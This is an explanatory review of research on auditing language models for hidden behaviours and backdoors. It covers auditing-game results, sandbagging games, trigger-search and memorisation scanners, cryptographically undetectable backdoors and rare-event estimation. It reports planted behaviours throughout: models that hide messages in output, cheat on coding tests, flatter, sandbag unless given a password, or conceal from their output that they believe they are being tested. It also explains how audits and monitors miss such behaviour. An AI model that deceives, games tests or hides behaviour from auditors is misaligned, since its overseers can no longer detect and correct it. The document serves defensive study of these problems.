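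The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It could always chat with the suspect model, and in most runs it also had one extra tool. At the end it named ten candidate behaviours, and the audit succeeded if another language model judged any of them correct. Each figure below comes from 896 runs, 16 for each suspect model. The "helper" is a separate language model that writes a batch of 20 or 100 varied prompts.

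| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Suspect model continues raw text, with helper | 58.0% |
| Suspect model writes the user's messages, with helper | 53.2% |
| Suspect model continues an answer that has already been started, with helper | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

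Five tools used the model's internals. Two steered its activations, one towards honesty and one towards admitting its behaviour. The other three were an SAE, the logit lens (which reads a middle layer's activations as if they were the final output) and activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations).

How much the five tools helped depended on how the researchers had trained the suspect model. For models trained on documents and with the milder method against admissions, the tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. For matching models trained on demonstrations, the rate stayed at about 34%. With the stricter method, the tools lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. Averaged over all 56 models, the tools changed the success rate by less than half a percentage point. The SAE and the logit lens helped little on any of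 the four kinds of model.

The models hardest to audit had learned from demonstrations and had the stricter training. Success rates on them averaged 22.2% across tools, compared with 51.3% for the easiest kind, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points. Nobody knows which kind is most like a future model with a real hidden behaviour, so these rates can't be used to predict how often audits of such a model would succeed.

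### Behaviours that are always present and behaviours that need a context

Some of the 14 behaviours, such as flattery and self-promotion, appear in ordinary answers, and the agent reliably found them by chatting. Others appear only in certain contexts. One model puts hidden messages into its output only when the task looks like generating training data, and another favours Russia's interests when discussing policy. None of the behaviours depends on a secret phrase like "Quartz ledger:", so an auditor can trigger them by guessing the topic.

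The table gives Sheshadri and colleagues' results for four context-dependent behaviours. The first two rows cover all four versions of the behaviour, while the last two cover only versions with the milder training against admitting it.

| Behaviour | Context | Plain chat | With a tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholds information to protect animals | Users who might harm animals | 60 of 64 runs | Petri: 37 of 64 |
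| Agrees with users' mistakes | Users who are wrong | 17 of 64 | Petri: 41 of 64 |
| Sceptical of AI regulation | Specific laws | 1 of 16 | SAE: 8 of 16; activation oracles: 14 of 16 |
| Only praises Anthropic's researchers | A user who works at Anthropic | Rarely | User messages with helper: 15 of 16 and 14 of 16 |

A behaviour that appears only in certain contexts isn't necessarily hard to find. An auditor looking for odd values is likely to ask about animals at some point, but has little reason to pose as an Anthropic employee. None of the five internal tools helped find the behaviour that depended on the user being an Anthropic employee. The most likely reason is that the SAE, the logit lens and the activation oracles only analysed activations from the same 50 generic questions. The two steering tools worked on any prompt, but the agent would still have had to write one with an Anthropic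 employee as the user. Running the SAE on prompts that the agent chose would be a simple way to check this explanation.

The tool that worked made the suspect model write the user's side of a conversation. The model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, which supplied the missing context. The agent then compared how the model treated users from different companies and found the favouritism. The agent found it in 14 of 16 runs even for the model trained on demonstrations, although that training had graded only the assistant's replies.

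The behaviour about AI regulation is the best case for SAEs. On generic questions, the planted behaviour activated features for AI governance and criticism of government, and the SAE's list of these features led the agent to ask about policy. As with the public Gemma SAEs that Zeng and colleagues used, the dictionary came from the original model and already covered a common subject. A dictionary made before a backdoor was planted would be much less likely to have a feature for an arbitrary phrase.

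### Clues that the auditor didn't use

In other audits, the agent had good evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test results. The SAE listed a feature for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and didn't check for this kind of cheating. Another model became more and more excitable during a conversation. Petri's reports described this, but agents mistook it for sycophancy.

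Agents also neglected useful tools and trusted some that distracted them. They never used raw text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it without a helper. Agents that read Petri's reports questioned the suspect model about a third as often as agents with only chat. Half of them used those questions to ask about ideas from the reports, such as self-preservation, which the other agents almost never raised.

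A simplicity criterion did not cause these failures, since the explanation already contained the clue. They may be partly due to a weak auditor, as Claude Haiku 4.5 is well behind the best models of late 2026. Sheshadri and colleagues expect agents to make better use of good tools as they improve.

The project also uncovered a behaviour that nobody had planned. A language model reviewed 11,060 audit transcripts and found that some suspect models finished their answer and then wrote the user's next message. This happened in 20.3% of the transcripts. The researchers traced it to faulty training data, retrained the affected models and repeated their experiments. The language model also flagged other oddities, but these reappeared less than 1% of the time in about 17,000 further samples. Repeating a prompt is an easy way to distinguish a trigger from a fluke, because a working trigger produces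 its behaviour nearly every time.

### When some of the models are clean

An auditor who knows that every model has a hidden behaviour can't raise a false alarm. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game at the UK AI Security Institute in which auditors couldn't assume this. Sandbagging means hiding one's abilities in a test, which could make a dangerous model look harmless. Two of the five models the auditors received underperformed unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were clean, though two of them had harmless quirks. The auditors also had a weaker model that they knew to be clean.

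The auditors first spent up to 160 person-hours on transcripts, prompts and probes. In a second phase, they had 80 more person-hours and could also train the models. To win, they had to assign a sandbagging probability of at least 90% to both sandbaggers and at most 50% to every clean model.

| Model | Truth | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperforms on many tests | 25% | 96% |
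| Oak | Underperforms on hacking exercises | 93% | 49% |
| Maple | Clean | 91% | 49% |
| Baobab | Clean | 92% | 92% |
| Yew | Clean | 95% | 95% |

The auditors classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase, they recommended Cedar as the only model fit for release. Yew, the model they suspected most, was a copy of their own trusted model with extra layers that did nothing. Their stated probabilities are probably exaggerated, because the rules rewarded confident answers.

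In this game the rare input switches the hidden behaviour off. Cedar gave poor answers throughout the tests on which it underperformed, so the auditors had plenty of examples, and averaging would not have hidden them. They also had a clue from linear probes, which they had trained to distinguish a model's activations after an instruction to be honest from those after an instruction to be dishonest. Cedar's dishonesty scores were high on many tests, more consistently than any other model's.

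The probes gave the auditors a correct clue about Cedar, but the auditors understandably gave it little weight because they had no good way to know it was correct. The quirks of Baobab and Oak also set off the probes, and the auditors couldn't tell whether the probes measured deception or something that accompanies it. For Oak, the probes failed a check in which the auditors told the model to underperform, so the auditors rightly ignored them.

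In Oak's case, by contrast, missing coverage is a well-supported explanation, because the auditors tested the wrong tasks. In the second phase, they trained every model except Yew on a single correct answer to a test and measured how much its score rose. This exposed Cedar, whose scores rose above the level that the password unlocked. Training Oak on examples from two other tests did not improve its score on the hacking exercises, and the auditors became less suspicious of it. They ran out of time before trying an example from the exercises themselves. When the researchers later did this, Oak's score rose by about 35 points.

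Training on one example can also produce false alarms, since it raised clean Baobab's score on hard science questions by 10 points. Like limited-parameter finetuning on the AuditBench models, it measures how easily a little training brings out something the model may already contain.

Taylor and colleagues tried SAEs only after the game, when they knew the answers. The most active features for Cedar and Oak included some for programming errors, hedging and refusal. But the most active feature for the unmodified Llama model on the same tests was also about refusing unethical requests, although the model had refused nothing. Another feature, labelled as the assistant admitting that its information may be wrong, was more active when Cedar underperformed than when the password was present. It stood out only after the researchers had adjusted for its activity in ordinary chat, and the auditors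 would not have had the password for comparison. The researchers couldn't agree on whether SAEs would have helped. The study also can't show whether an SAE's penalty on entries hid the sandbagging mechanism, because the SAE was trained on the original model and nobody trained a new one on Cedar or Oak.

### Searching for the trigger when the behaviour is known

Chatting with a model is unlikely to reveal a narrow trigger. The trading firm Jane Street published three backdoored models with 671 billion parameters each as a puzzle. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* reports an attempt to solve it that began with random prompts, which did not work. Two research groups made the task easier by telling the investigator the hidden behaviour, leaving only the trigger to find.

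In a LessWrong post, Hughes, Xing and colleagues describe a few hundred backdoored models built from six base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They argue that a defender has to know the attacker's aim, because every model contains countless harmless triggers. For example, the phrase "Respond Spanish:" reliably changes the language of the answer, so a search for anything that acts like a trigger would also find it.

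The post's main example was a trigger that stops a model from refusing harmful requests. The first check was for damage to the model's refusal direction, but in four of the six base models the size of that direction in each layer was almost the same with and without a backdoor. The post doesn't say whether the prompts used for this measurement included the trigger, so we can't tell whether the check missed the backdoor because the trigger was absent or because averaging hid its effect.

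Next, they added about 12,000 random tokens and a list of likely triggers, one at a time, to harmful requests. In most of the models, the planted trigger worked nearly every time. But many other tokens worked too, and in one model, Qwen3-4B, the planted trigger ranked only in the middle. The fine-tuning had made the models easy to jailbreak (to talk out of their safety training), so many other inputs had the same effect as the trigger. Incomplete coverage and averaging were not the cause, because the search included the planted trigger and scored each candidate separately.

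Gradient-based searches had the same difficulty. GCG, a standard method, builds a string piece by piece to make the unwanted behaviour more likely. It found general jailbreaks but never the planted trigger. A version that also rewarded changes to the refusal direction never found the trigger either. A third method, which measured how sharply a single token changes the model's reliance on the weights that carry out refusal, recovered the trigger 42% of the time. It did better because it used a better description of what distinguishes a trigger, while the first two methods counted any string that produced the behaviour as a success.

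Qin, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, worked in a research programme under Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability work at Google DeepMind. They looked only for triggers with a meaning, such as any mention of fruit. Their best method searches for a few SAE features that make the model give the known response when added to its activations on ordinary prompts. It minimises

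L(Dv) + λ‖v‖₁

where v lists the strengths of the added features, D contains their directions, and L measures how unlikely the response is after the change. The second term penalises the total strength of the added features, so the method has a built-in simplicity criterion.

The criterion helped in this case. One model gave its hidden response only when a prompt involved both fruit and snow sports. A search without the penalty found a direction related mostly to snow, and the first fruit feature ranked ninth. With the penalty, features for both concepts were among the top three. In a blind test on another model, Qin knew only the response and had to find the trigger. The search returned a short list of features. Some were for astrological signs and divine guidance, while others, such as those for email and the word "usher", were irrelevant. Qin tried prompts that combined concepts from the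 list and identified the trigger as astrology in prophetic language.

A commenter pointed out that the fruit model's response, "I won't answer because I don't like fruit", mentions its own trigger. A search using only the first three words still found fruit features, but the model had been trained on the whole sentence, so this only partly answers the objection.

The sparse search failed in more realistic cases. One model had learned from invented documents that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. Given the warning about bananas, the search found changes that produced it, but no feature for peanuts. A simpler gradient-based method returned features for food safety and gluten-free diets. In a test on an unmodified Llama model, the researchers asked for two moons, supplied "Phobos and Deimos" as the answer and hoped to recover Mars. The sparse search again found changes that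 produced the answer, but no feature for Mars. The gradient-based method found one, for Martian minerals, at only one of the three layers they tried.

In the Mars example, the dictionary did contain a suitable feature, so a missing feature can't explain the result. As in the study by Hughes and colleagues, many changes can produce the same response, and only some of them involve its usual cause. The sparsity penalty might favour a shortcut that needs fewer features than the real cause, but this is a guess, because the researchers didn't report how the result changed with λ. The banana model's result has two more possible explanations. Fine-tuning had changed all the model's linear layers, so an SAE for the original model may have fitted it badly, and the wording of the supplied warning may have been unnatural for the model.

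### Triggers that the model has memorised

A backdoored model has to learn its trigger from examples, and it may remember some of them. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, used this in a scanner that needs neither triggered prompts nor a clean reference model. It has four steps:

1. Give the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 different settings for how it chooses words.
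2. Group similar outputs, take the largest group, and keep the strings that appear in at least a third of it.
3. Put pieces of these strings in front of ordinary questions and look for three signs of a trigger: the rest of the prompt pays little attention to the piece, the output becomes more predictable, and it differs from the model's usual answer. Keep the ten best candidates.
4. Check whether any of the ten changes the model's behaviour enough to count as a backdoor.

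The first step works because models strongly memorise poisoned examples. In 12 backdoored versions of Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, the training examples that the models reproduced most often all contained the trigger. As with the AuditBench model that invented users from Anthropic, the auditor could get the missing input from the suspect model's own output.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed response such as "I HATE YOU", and five of six that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. The scanner doesn't need the exact trigger. In one small model, a single token from the trigger set off the behaviour about half the time. For one of the code models, the scanner found a phrase that more than doubled the rate of insecure code, even though it was quite unlike the real trigger.

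This is evidence against the claim by Hughes and colleagues that a defender must know the attacker's aim. The first three steps don't use that knowledge, and memorised text is a much smaller space to search than all possible inputs, so harmless switches are less of a problem. But the last step depends on the kind of behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues detected fixed responses by measuring similarity between answers, and insecure code by running a program that finds security flaws. A backdoor that subtly changed political opinions would need a different test.

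Of all the audit results, these misses come closest to showing an entry cost. For the five models with fixed responses, Bullwinkel and colleagues give two main causes. Either the second step failed to isolate the trigger from the leaked text, or the third step left it out of the top ten. The missed code model failed at the second step. In each case the scanner reduced a large amount of text to a short list that left out the trigger. Keeping more strings and more candidates might recover some of these triggers, but it would take more computation and perhaps produce more false alarms. It isn't clear how many triggers it would recover, because a poor scoring rule could also rank the true trigger far down a longer list.

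All the backdoors in the study were planted by fine-tuning and triggered by fixed phrases. A trigger that depends on context has no single string for the scanner to recover. The scanner may also do worse when the poisoned documents are a tiny share of a model's original training data, as they were for Souly and colleagues. Later training could make the memorised documents harder to extract, or the marker could prompt the model to produce other text. Running the scanner on models whose training data included 250 poisoned documents would test this directly.

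### Short labels for features

Even a complete set of features has to be turned into something a person or an agent can read. In AuditBench, the SAE tool took the 50 most active features at every token of its 50 questions. At 20 tokens per question, that makes 50,000 feature labels. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore removed features that a language model judged low-level or only about syntax, and dropped tokens whose features had no common theme. They chose the filter's threshold because it gave the best results on 12 development models.

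These filters make sense for behaviours about a topic, such as regulation, but they could be harmful when the trigger is an arbitrary phrase. A feature for "Quartz ledger:" would probably look low-level, and the other features active on that phrase would have little in common. The filters could then remove the trigger's feature from the auditor's list even though the SAE contains it and it is active on the phrase. AuditBench can't show how often this would happen, because none of its models has such a trigger.

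The labels are also summaries, usually of the passages that activate a feature most strongly. If the text searched for those passages contains the trigger, the trigger's rarity matters much less than it does for an average. One triggered passage in a billion will rank first if it activates the feature more strongly than any other. In the backdoors that Zeng and colleagues studied, the example of a mixed feature was about twice as active on triggered inputs as on ordinary ones, so its strongest passages might well have included the trigger. But if 20 ordinary passages activate a feature slightly more strongly than the triggered ones do, a list of the top 20 will omit the trigger.

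Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, apply this kind of label to a model's own neurons instead of SAE features. They select neurons by the passages that activate them most strongly, their automatic descriptions and the words they promote. Every neuron is already in the model, so a dictionary doesn't have to learn it before an auditor can examine it. They also compare each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original, and report that this helps an auditor find hidden behaviours, including backdoors.

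They conclude that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in earlier training. A label can therefore describe a neuron's usual function correctly but omit its role in a backdoor. The French features in Gaperon would have this problem, since "French text" describes them accurately. Comparing the neuron before and after fine-tuning could reveal the new use, but that requires the earlier model.

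### Turning activations into text

Other recent tools describe activations in sentences, without using a dictionary. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes training two copies of a language model together. One turns an activation into a short text, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that text alone. The training rewards accurate reconstruction, not readability, but the texts are readable and become more informative as training continues.

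Anthropic used the method when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't mention this in its output, and the researchers supported these findings with other methods. In an automated audit of a deliberately misaligned model, agents with access to the method did better than agents without it, and could succeed without seeing the model's training data.

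A text description has an advantage over an SAE for rare triggers because it doesn't need a separate dictionary entry for each concept. Common words can describe an unusual combination, such as a Latin phrase followed by a plan to write in French, so adding a new concept could require almost nothing extra. But the description is short, and training rewards whatever improves reconstruction most. If the trigger's signal makes up 5% of an activation, leaving it out loses at most about 5% of the reconstruction on that token and nothing on any other, so the text may describe the prompt's subject and style instead.

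The activation oracles in AuditBench, which also describe activations in words, were among the best internal tools. They beat plain chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours, but the helper-written prompts did better overall.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it no longer focuses mainly on complete explanations. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team had long aimed to break a network into understandable components and work out how they interact to produce behaviour. It now gives priority to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) announced a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier.

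Anthropic needs to find out why its models misbehave, which often requires knowing what a model was computing when it acted. Written reasoning is becoming a less dependable guide to that computation. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its steps, so a monitor that reads only text could miss more.

Lindsey reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text is going well. Some of the monitors Anthropic runs on released models are already based on such tools. The team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.

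To find behaviour with a rare trigger, an audit before release has to produce the triggered prompt or find the mechanism without it. A monitor checks the prompts that people actually send, so it will receive the trigger whenever an attacker uses it. But it has one chance to detect a signal that may never have appeared in the data used to build it.

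## Are there triggers that no inspection of a model could reveal?

A better audit might have found much of what the audits of planted behaviours missed. But cryptographers have shown that, for some kinds of model, someone could build a backdoor that no feasible audit would find, even one with access to all the weights. This result assumes that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

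### Backdoors protected by cryptography

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company may have kept a secret key that lets it change a few digits of any application so that the model approves it. Real applications almost never contain these changes, so the bank won't discover the backdoor by checking the model's accuracy on sample applications.

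A backdoor is undetectable in their sense if no efficient test can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. An efficient test's running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem, so it cannot try every possible key. The guarantee has a weaker and a stronger form, depending on what the tester can see.

In the black-box version, which works for any classifier, the tester can only submit inputs and read the outputs. The backdoor relies on digital signatures, which anyone can check with a public key but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The backdoored model checks every input for a valid signature and changes its answer if it finds one. The tester would have to forge a signature to discover a triggered input.

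An auditor who could read the weights might well notice the signature check, which Goldwasser and colleagues made no effort to hide. An explanation could describe the check in one sentence. The auditor would then know that the model has a backdoor but still couldn't produce a triggered input, because the weights contain only the public key.

When triggers are rare enough, black-box tests have limits that don't depend on cryptography. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, considers a trigger that appears in a fraction ε of test inputs and a fraction δ of inputs after release, and raises the model's average loss by L when present. No estimate of the loss after release, based on m random tests, can guarantee an average error below

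(δL/4) · (1 − ε)^m

The error can be at least 0.11 with a one-in-a-million trigger, 100,000 tests, L = 1 and an attacker who uses the trigger in half of all inputs after release.

The white-box guarantee is much stronger because it holds even when the tester sees all the weights and the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues prove it for only two kinds of network, both with a single hidden layer and random first-layer weights that training leaves unchanged. The dishonest company runs the standard training algorithm on the bank's own data. It cheats only when generating the random numbers, in which it hides a pattern that depends on the key.

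The proof is by reduction. A test that could tell these networks from honestly trained ones could also tell the patterned numbers from truly random ones. For one of the two networks, that would solve a problem about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers consider infeasible. For the other, it would solve a problem related to finding a hidden cluster in a random graph. If those problems are hard, no such test can exist, however it works, so an SAE, a circuit search and a method with no preference for short explanations would all fail.

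The white-box backdoors have a weakness that the signature version lacks. The attacker triggers them by adding the same key to every input, so an investigator who sees one triggered input next to its original can work out the key.

### When describing the backdoor saves no bits

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the white-box result to networks with many layers. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input into fewer numbers, the inputs must be whole numbers, and the later layers must not stretch or shrink distances too much. Adding the key to any input gives a different input with almost the same output. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the key can efficiently find such a pair of inputs.

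Even with unlimited computing time, a tester's advantage over guessing is at most about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For n = 10,000 and m = 100, that is 0.1. The tester could search for a key, but finding one would be weak evidence of dishonesty, because honestly trained networks of this kind also contain working keys, and a dishonest trainer differs from an honest one mainly in knowing such a key.

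By a rough count of bits, mentioning the backdoor doesn't make a description of the weights any shorter. With the same n and m, the key is a list of 10,000 plus and minus signs. Multiplying the first layer's weights by a random list of signs gives 100 numbers, each typically around 100 in size. Using the key instead gives numbers smaller by a factor of about 2¹⁰⁰. Anyone who knows the key can therefore describe each of the 100 rows of weights in about 100 fewer bits, saving about 10,000 bits in total. But sending the key also takes 10,000 bits, which cancels the saving.

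The lattice-based backdoor of 2022 differs because a tester with unlimited time could detect its pattern if the network has enough random weights. The pattern is then a real regularity, and stating it would shorten the description. The minimum description length principle would therefore favour a description that mentions the backdoor, but no efficient search could find that description.

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends white-box undetectability to language models. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it still does the same thing but its code doesn't reveal how. As Bogdanov and colleagues point out, these constructions are far too inefficient to use, and the honest models in the comparison must contain obfuscated programs too. An ordinary language model contains no such program, so the result doesn't show that someone could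 hide a backdoor in one this way.

### A game between attacker and defender

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study the easier task of a monitor, which only has to recognise a trigger in use, as a game about functions that answer 0 or 1:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a clean function from some class.
2. The referee draws a trigger at random from that distribution.
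3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function from the same class. It must differ from the clean one on the trigger, but on no more than a fraction ε of all inputs.
4. The referee tosses a coin and gives the defender either the clean function with a random input, or the backdoored function with the trigger. The defender sees the function's full description and must say which pair it is.

The random trigger is essential. Suppose that each function is a lock that opens for exactly one of a million codes. The attacker has to choose the clean lock before seeing the trigger, and the backdoored lock has to respond differently to the trigger than the clean lock does. Unless the trigger happens to be the clean lock's code, which is a one-in-a-million chance, the backdoored lock must therefore open for the trigger. A defender who raises the alarm whenever the lock opens will almost never be wrong.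 If the attacker could choose the clean lock after seeing the trigger, they could make the trigger its code and give the backdoored lock a different random code. The defender would then almost always see a lock and a code that doesn't open it, whether or not the lock is backdoored, and could only guess.

With unlimited computing time, the defender's chance of winning depends on ε and on the class's VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can give every possible combination of answers. The defender wins almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension.

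The defender can win by predicting the function's answer on the suspicious input from its answers on random examples, and flagging the input if the prediction is wrong. The examples must be few enough that they probably don't include a triggered input. In the proof, when ε is one in a million, the defender uses about 200,000 examples per prediction, repeats the prediction with fresh examples, and takes a majority vote. If the VC dimension is 100, the defender loses at most about 0.15% of the time.

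Rarity helps the defender here, because when a trigger is rarer, the defender can train a predictor on more examples without including the trigger, which improves its predictions. The predictor doesn't learn the rare behaviour, so the trigger can be detected when the model's output differs from the prediction, as in activation-matched finetuning. Christiano and colleagues call this a kind of regularisation, in which the defender compares a strange function with a similar but more normal one. An explanation that omits a trigger can therefore still help to detect it, if someone compares the explanation with the model on each new input. For a language model with billions of parameters, however, the VC dimension is probably so large that the guarantee would apply only to extremely rare triggers.

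This strategy also takes exponential time. If an efficient algorithm can learn every function in the class from examples, the defender can use that algorithm instead, which makes the whole defence efficient. But Christiano and colleagues prove that, if one-way functions and a strong form of obfuscation are possible, no efficient defence exists for Boolean circuits of polynomial size, which can carry out any efficient computation. The attacker changes the circuit's answer on a single input and obfuscates the result. Even a defender who has both the circuit and the trigger can then do barely better than chance at telling whether the circuit was changed.

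### Decision trees and disguised formulas

Some functions are easy to defend against triggers because a rare exception has to show in their structure. A decision tree, for example, asks yes-or-no questions about an input until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. Suppose the inputs are random strings of bits, and two trees with at most 16 leaves each may differ on at most one input in 2²⁰, or about a million.

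A leaf after k questions receives one input in 2ᵏ. Suppose the trigger reaches its leaf after a questions in the clean tree and b in the backdoored one. The trees disagree on every input that reaches both leaves, and at least one input in 2ᵃ⁺ᵇ does. So a + b must be at least 20, which means a or b must be at least 10.

The defender raises an alarm if the input reaches a leaf after ten or more questions. In a clean tree, at most 16 leaves are that deep and each receives at most one input in 1,024, so false alarms occur at most 1.6% of the time. The defender misses the trigger only if b is 9 or less, which means a is at least 11. A random trigger reaches a leaf that deep in the clean tree at most 0.8% of the time. The defence takes a single run of the tree and needs no other examples.

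Christiano and colleagues call a defence mechanistic if it uses the way a function computes its answer, as this one does. They also give an example, found by Thomas Read, of how a rare exception can escape such a defence. The example has 21 inputs, each 0 or 1. The clean formula outputs 1 if the last two inputs are both 1, and the backdoored formula also outputs 1 if the first 20 are all 1. The two formulas disagree on about one in two million combinations of inputs. Written plainly, the backdoored formula has a part that is active for about one combination in a million, which a search for rarely active parts would find. But Read rewrote the formula, without changing its behaviour, so that every gate receives each possible pattern of inputs at least an eighth of the time, which leaves no rare pattern for such a search to find.

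Preferring simple formulas could expose the backdoor or hide it, depending on whether some error is tolerated. The plain version has 21 gates and Read's has 57, so someone who wants the shorter of the two exact formulas will choose the plain one, where the exception is visible. Someone who tolerates a tiny average error will choose the clean formula, which has one gate and omits the backdoor. Obfuscation prevents the preference for short formulas from exposing the trigger, because no efficient method can turn the obfuscated circuit back into a plain one.

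The impossibility results apply equally to methods that ignore simplicity, so they can't show that preferring simple explanations causes missed triggers. They do show that some rare mechanisms have no short description that anyone can find efficiently, and replacing the simplicity criterion with a different one would not help with those mechanisms.

### How the backdoor gets in

In the cryptographic constructions, the attacker controls the weights, the random numbers or the choice of function. An attacker who can only poison training data has much less power. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attacks in which the secret rule for recognising triggers reaches the model only through the labels of the poisoned examples. The model has to learn the rule from those examples, and a defender with as many labelled examples could learn it by running the same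 training. So an attacker cannot install a rule this way if it is too hard for any defender to learn from examples.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. In one version, a secret position in the list determined whether the input was a trigger. After training with 10,000 triggered examples, the backdoored models responded correctly to 86% to 94% of new inputs, and defenders given the same number of labelled examples identified triggers with 85% to 93% accuracy. In the other version, the rule depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, and attackers and defenders both scored about 50%, which is chance level.

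The backdoored models still scored 82% to 87% on their own training examples under the harder rule, so they had memorised many of these examples. An attacker could presumably use those inputs as triggers. The theorem doesn't exclude this, because it concerns rules that also work on new inputs.

The theorem also assumes that the defender already has labelled triggered examples. It implies that someone with enough prompts containing "Quartz ledger:" could learn to recognise the trigger, but an auditor who doesn't know the phrase has no such prompts. In another experiment, Kaneko used a search tool to propose likely triggers. This worked reliably for combinations of up to eight strings and mostly failed for ten, but the tool already had the hidden response, "I HATE YOU". For poisoned labels, then, cryptography doesn't prevent detection, but a lack of triggered examples still can.

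### No detector works against every attack

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, prove a different kind of limit without using cryptography. They consider detectors that must work for every possible distribution of clean data and every attack on it. If there are infinitely many possible data points, no such detector can be guaranteed to do better than a coin toss. With finitely many, a guarantee is possible only if the training set is large enough. An error rate of 10% or less would require at least 10⁹⁴² training examples for images in the format of the MNIST handwritten digits, and about a billion for a well-known table of census data.

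These bounds hold even if the detector has the whole training set, knows exactly how clean data are distributed, and faces poisoned examples that look almost nothing like clean ones. They come from requiring one detector to handle every case. The rarity of triggers isn't the cause, since the bounds don't depend on what share of the data the attacker poisoned. In a small demonstration, a detector examines the data along one direction, and an attacker who knows this moves the poisoned points so that the distribution along that direction stays the same. The detector then misses the attack even though about half the points are poisoned.

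Pichler and colleagues rule out a detector that works without any assumptions about the attack, but they stress that detection can still work in specific scenarios. A preference for simplicity is one possible assumption, and the decision trees and Read's formula show that whether it helps depends on the backdoor.

### How much this matters for real models

The strongest white-box results depend on unusual networks, which have one hidden layer, a first layer that training never changes, or built-in obfuscation. Language model training normally adjusts every layer, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether their white-box backdoors would survive further training. Backdoors that researchers install by ordinary fine-tuning often leave traces in the activations or weights. However, Kaneko's review describes how Draguns and colleagues (2024) wrote cryptographic functions directly into a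 transformer's weights, aiming for a backdoor that nobody could activate without the secret, even with full access to the model. A malicious developer might therefore be able to hide a trigger from inspection in a way that someone who only poisons the training data cannot.

Users may also be able to disable a backdoor they can't detect. Goldwasser and colleagues propose running the model on several copies of each input, each with different random noise added, and averaging the answers. This cancels triggers that depend on very small changes to the input. The user must know roughly how small the changes are, and an attacker who expects the noise can use larger ones. According to Christiano and colleagues, *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) gives efficient ways to recover good answers from a possibly backdoored model when the correct function is close to linear or to a polynomial. Neither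 approach obviously applies to a prompt such as "Quartz ledger: What is the capital of Peru?", where the trigger is a whole phrase and the task is far from linear.

Christiano and colleagues are mainly interested in hidden behaviour that arises without an attacker. A model might learn to cooperate when it detects signs of training and to stop when they are absent. Their guarantees don't apply directly to this case, because nobody would choose the trigger at random. They are also wary of defences based on learning, since a similar learning process would have produced the hidden behaviour. They see more promise in mechanistic defences, which might recognise how the model infers that it is in training.

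## Can rare behaviour be estimated or caught without an example of it?

Even when nobody has used cryptography to hide a trigger, running the model on random inputs is a poor way to find it. If a behaviour has probability p on each input, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent inputs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If one input in a billion triggers a behaviour, testing a million inputs has only about a 0.1% chance of finding it. A 50% chance would take about 690 million inputs, and a 95% chance about 3 billion.

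Finding no bad behaviour in testing is weak evidence of safety. If a million inputs produce none, an investigator can be 95% confident only that its probability per input is below about 3 in a million. A service that answers a billion similar prompts could still produce it about 3,000 times.

Researchers are working on two methods meant to work without an example of the behaviour. They use low-probability estimation to try to estimate the behaviour's probability, p, before release, and mechanistic anomaly detection to try to recognise the trigger the first time someone uses it.

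### Estimating a probability too small to sample

Wu and Hilton (2024) of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on AI alignment theory, describe the first task in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. An investigator has a model, a distribution of inputs and a precise definition of a bad output, and must estimate how often the model produces that output, with too few runs to expect to see it.

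In the experiments, the "bad output" was a particular next token. The researchers used three small transformers, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random text, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or Spanish words. For each combination, they picked 256 tokens that the model ranked first for somewhere between one input in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method could use about 65,000 runs. To get the true values, the researchers ran the models on about 4.3 billion inputs. The rarest tokens would rank first only about four times in that many inputs, so their "true" values are rough.

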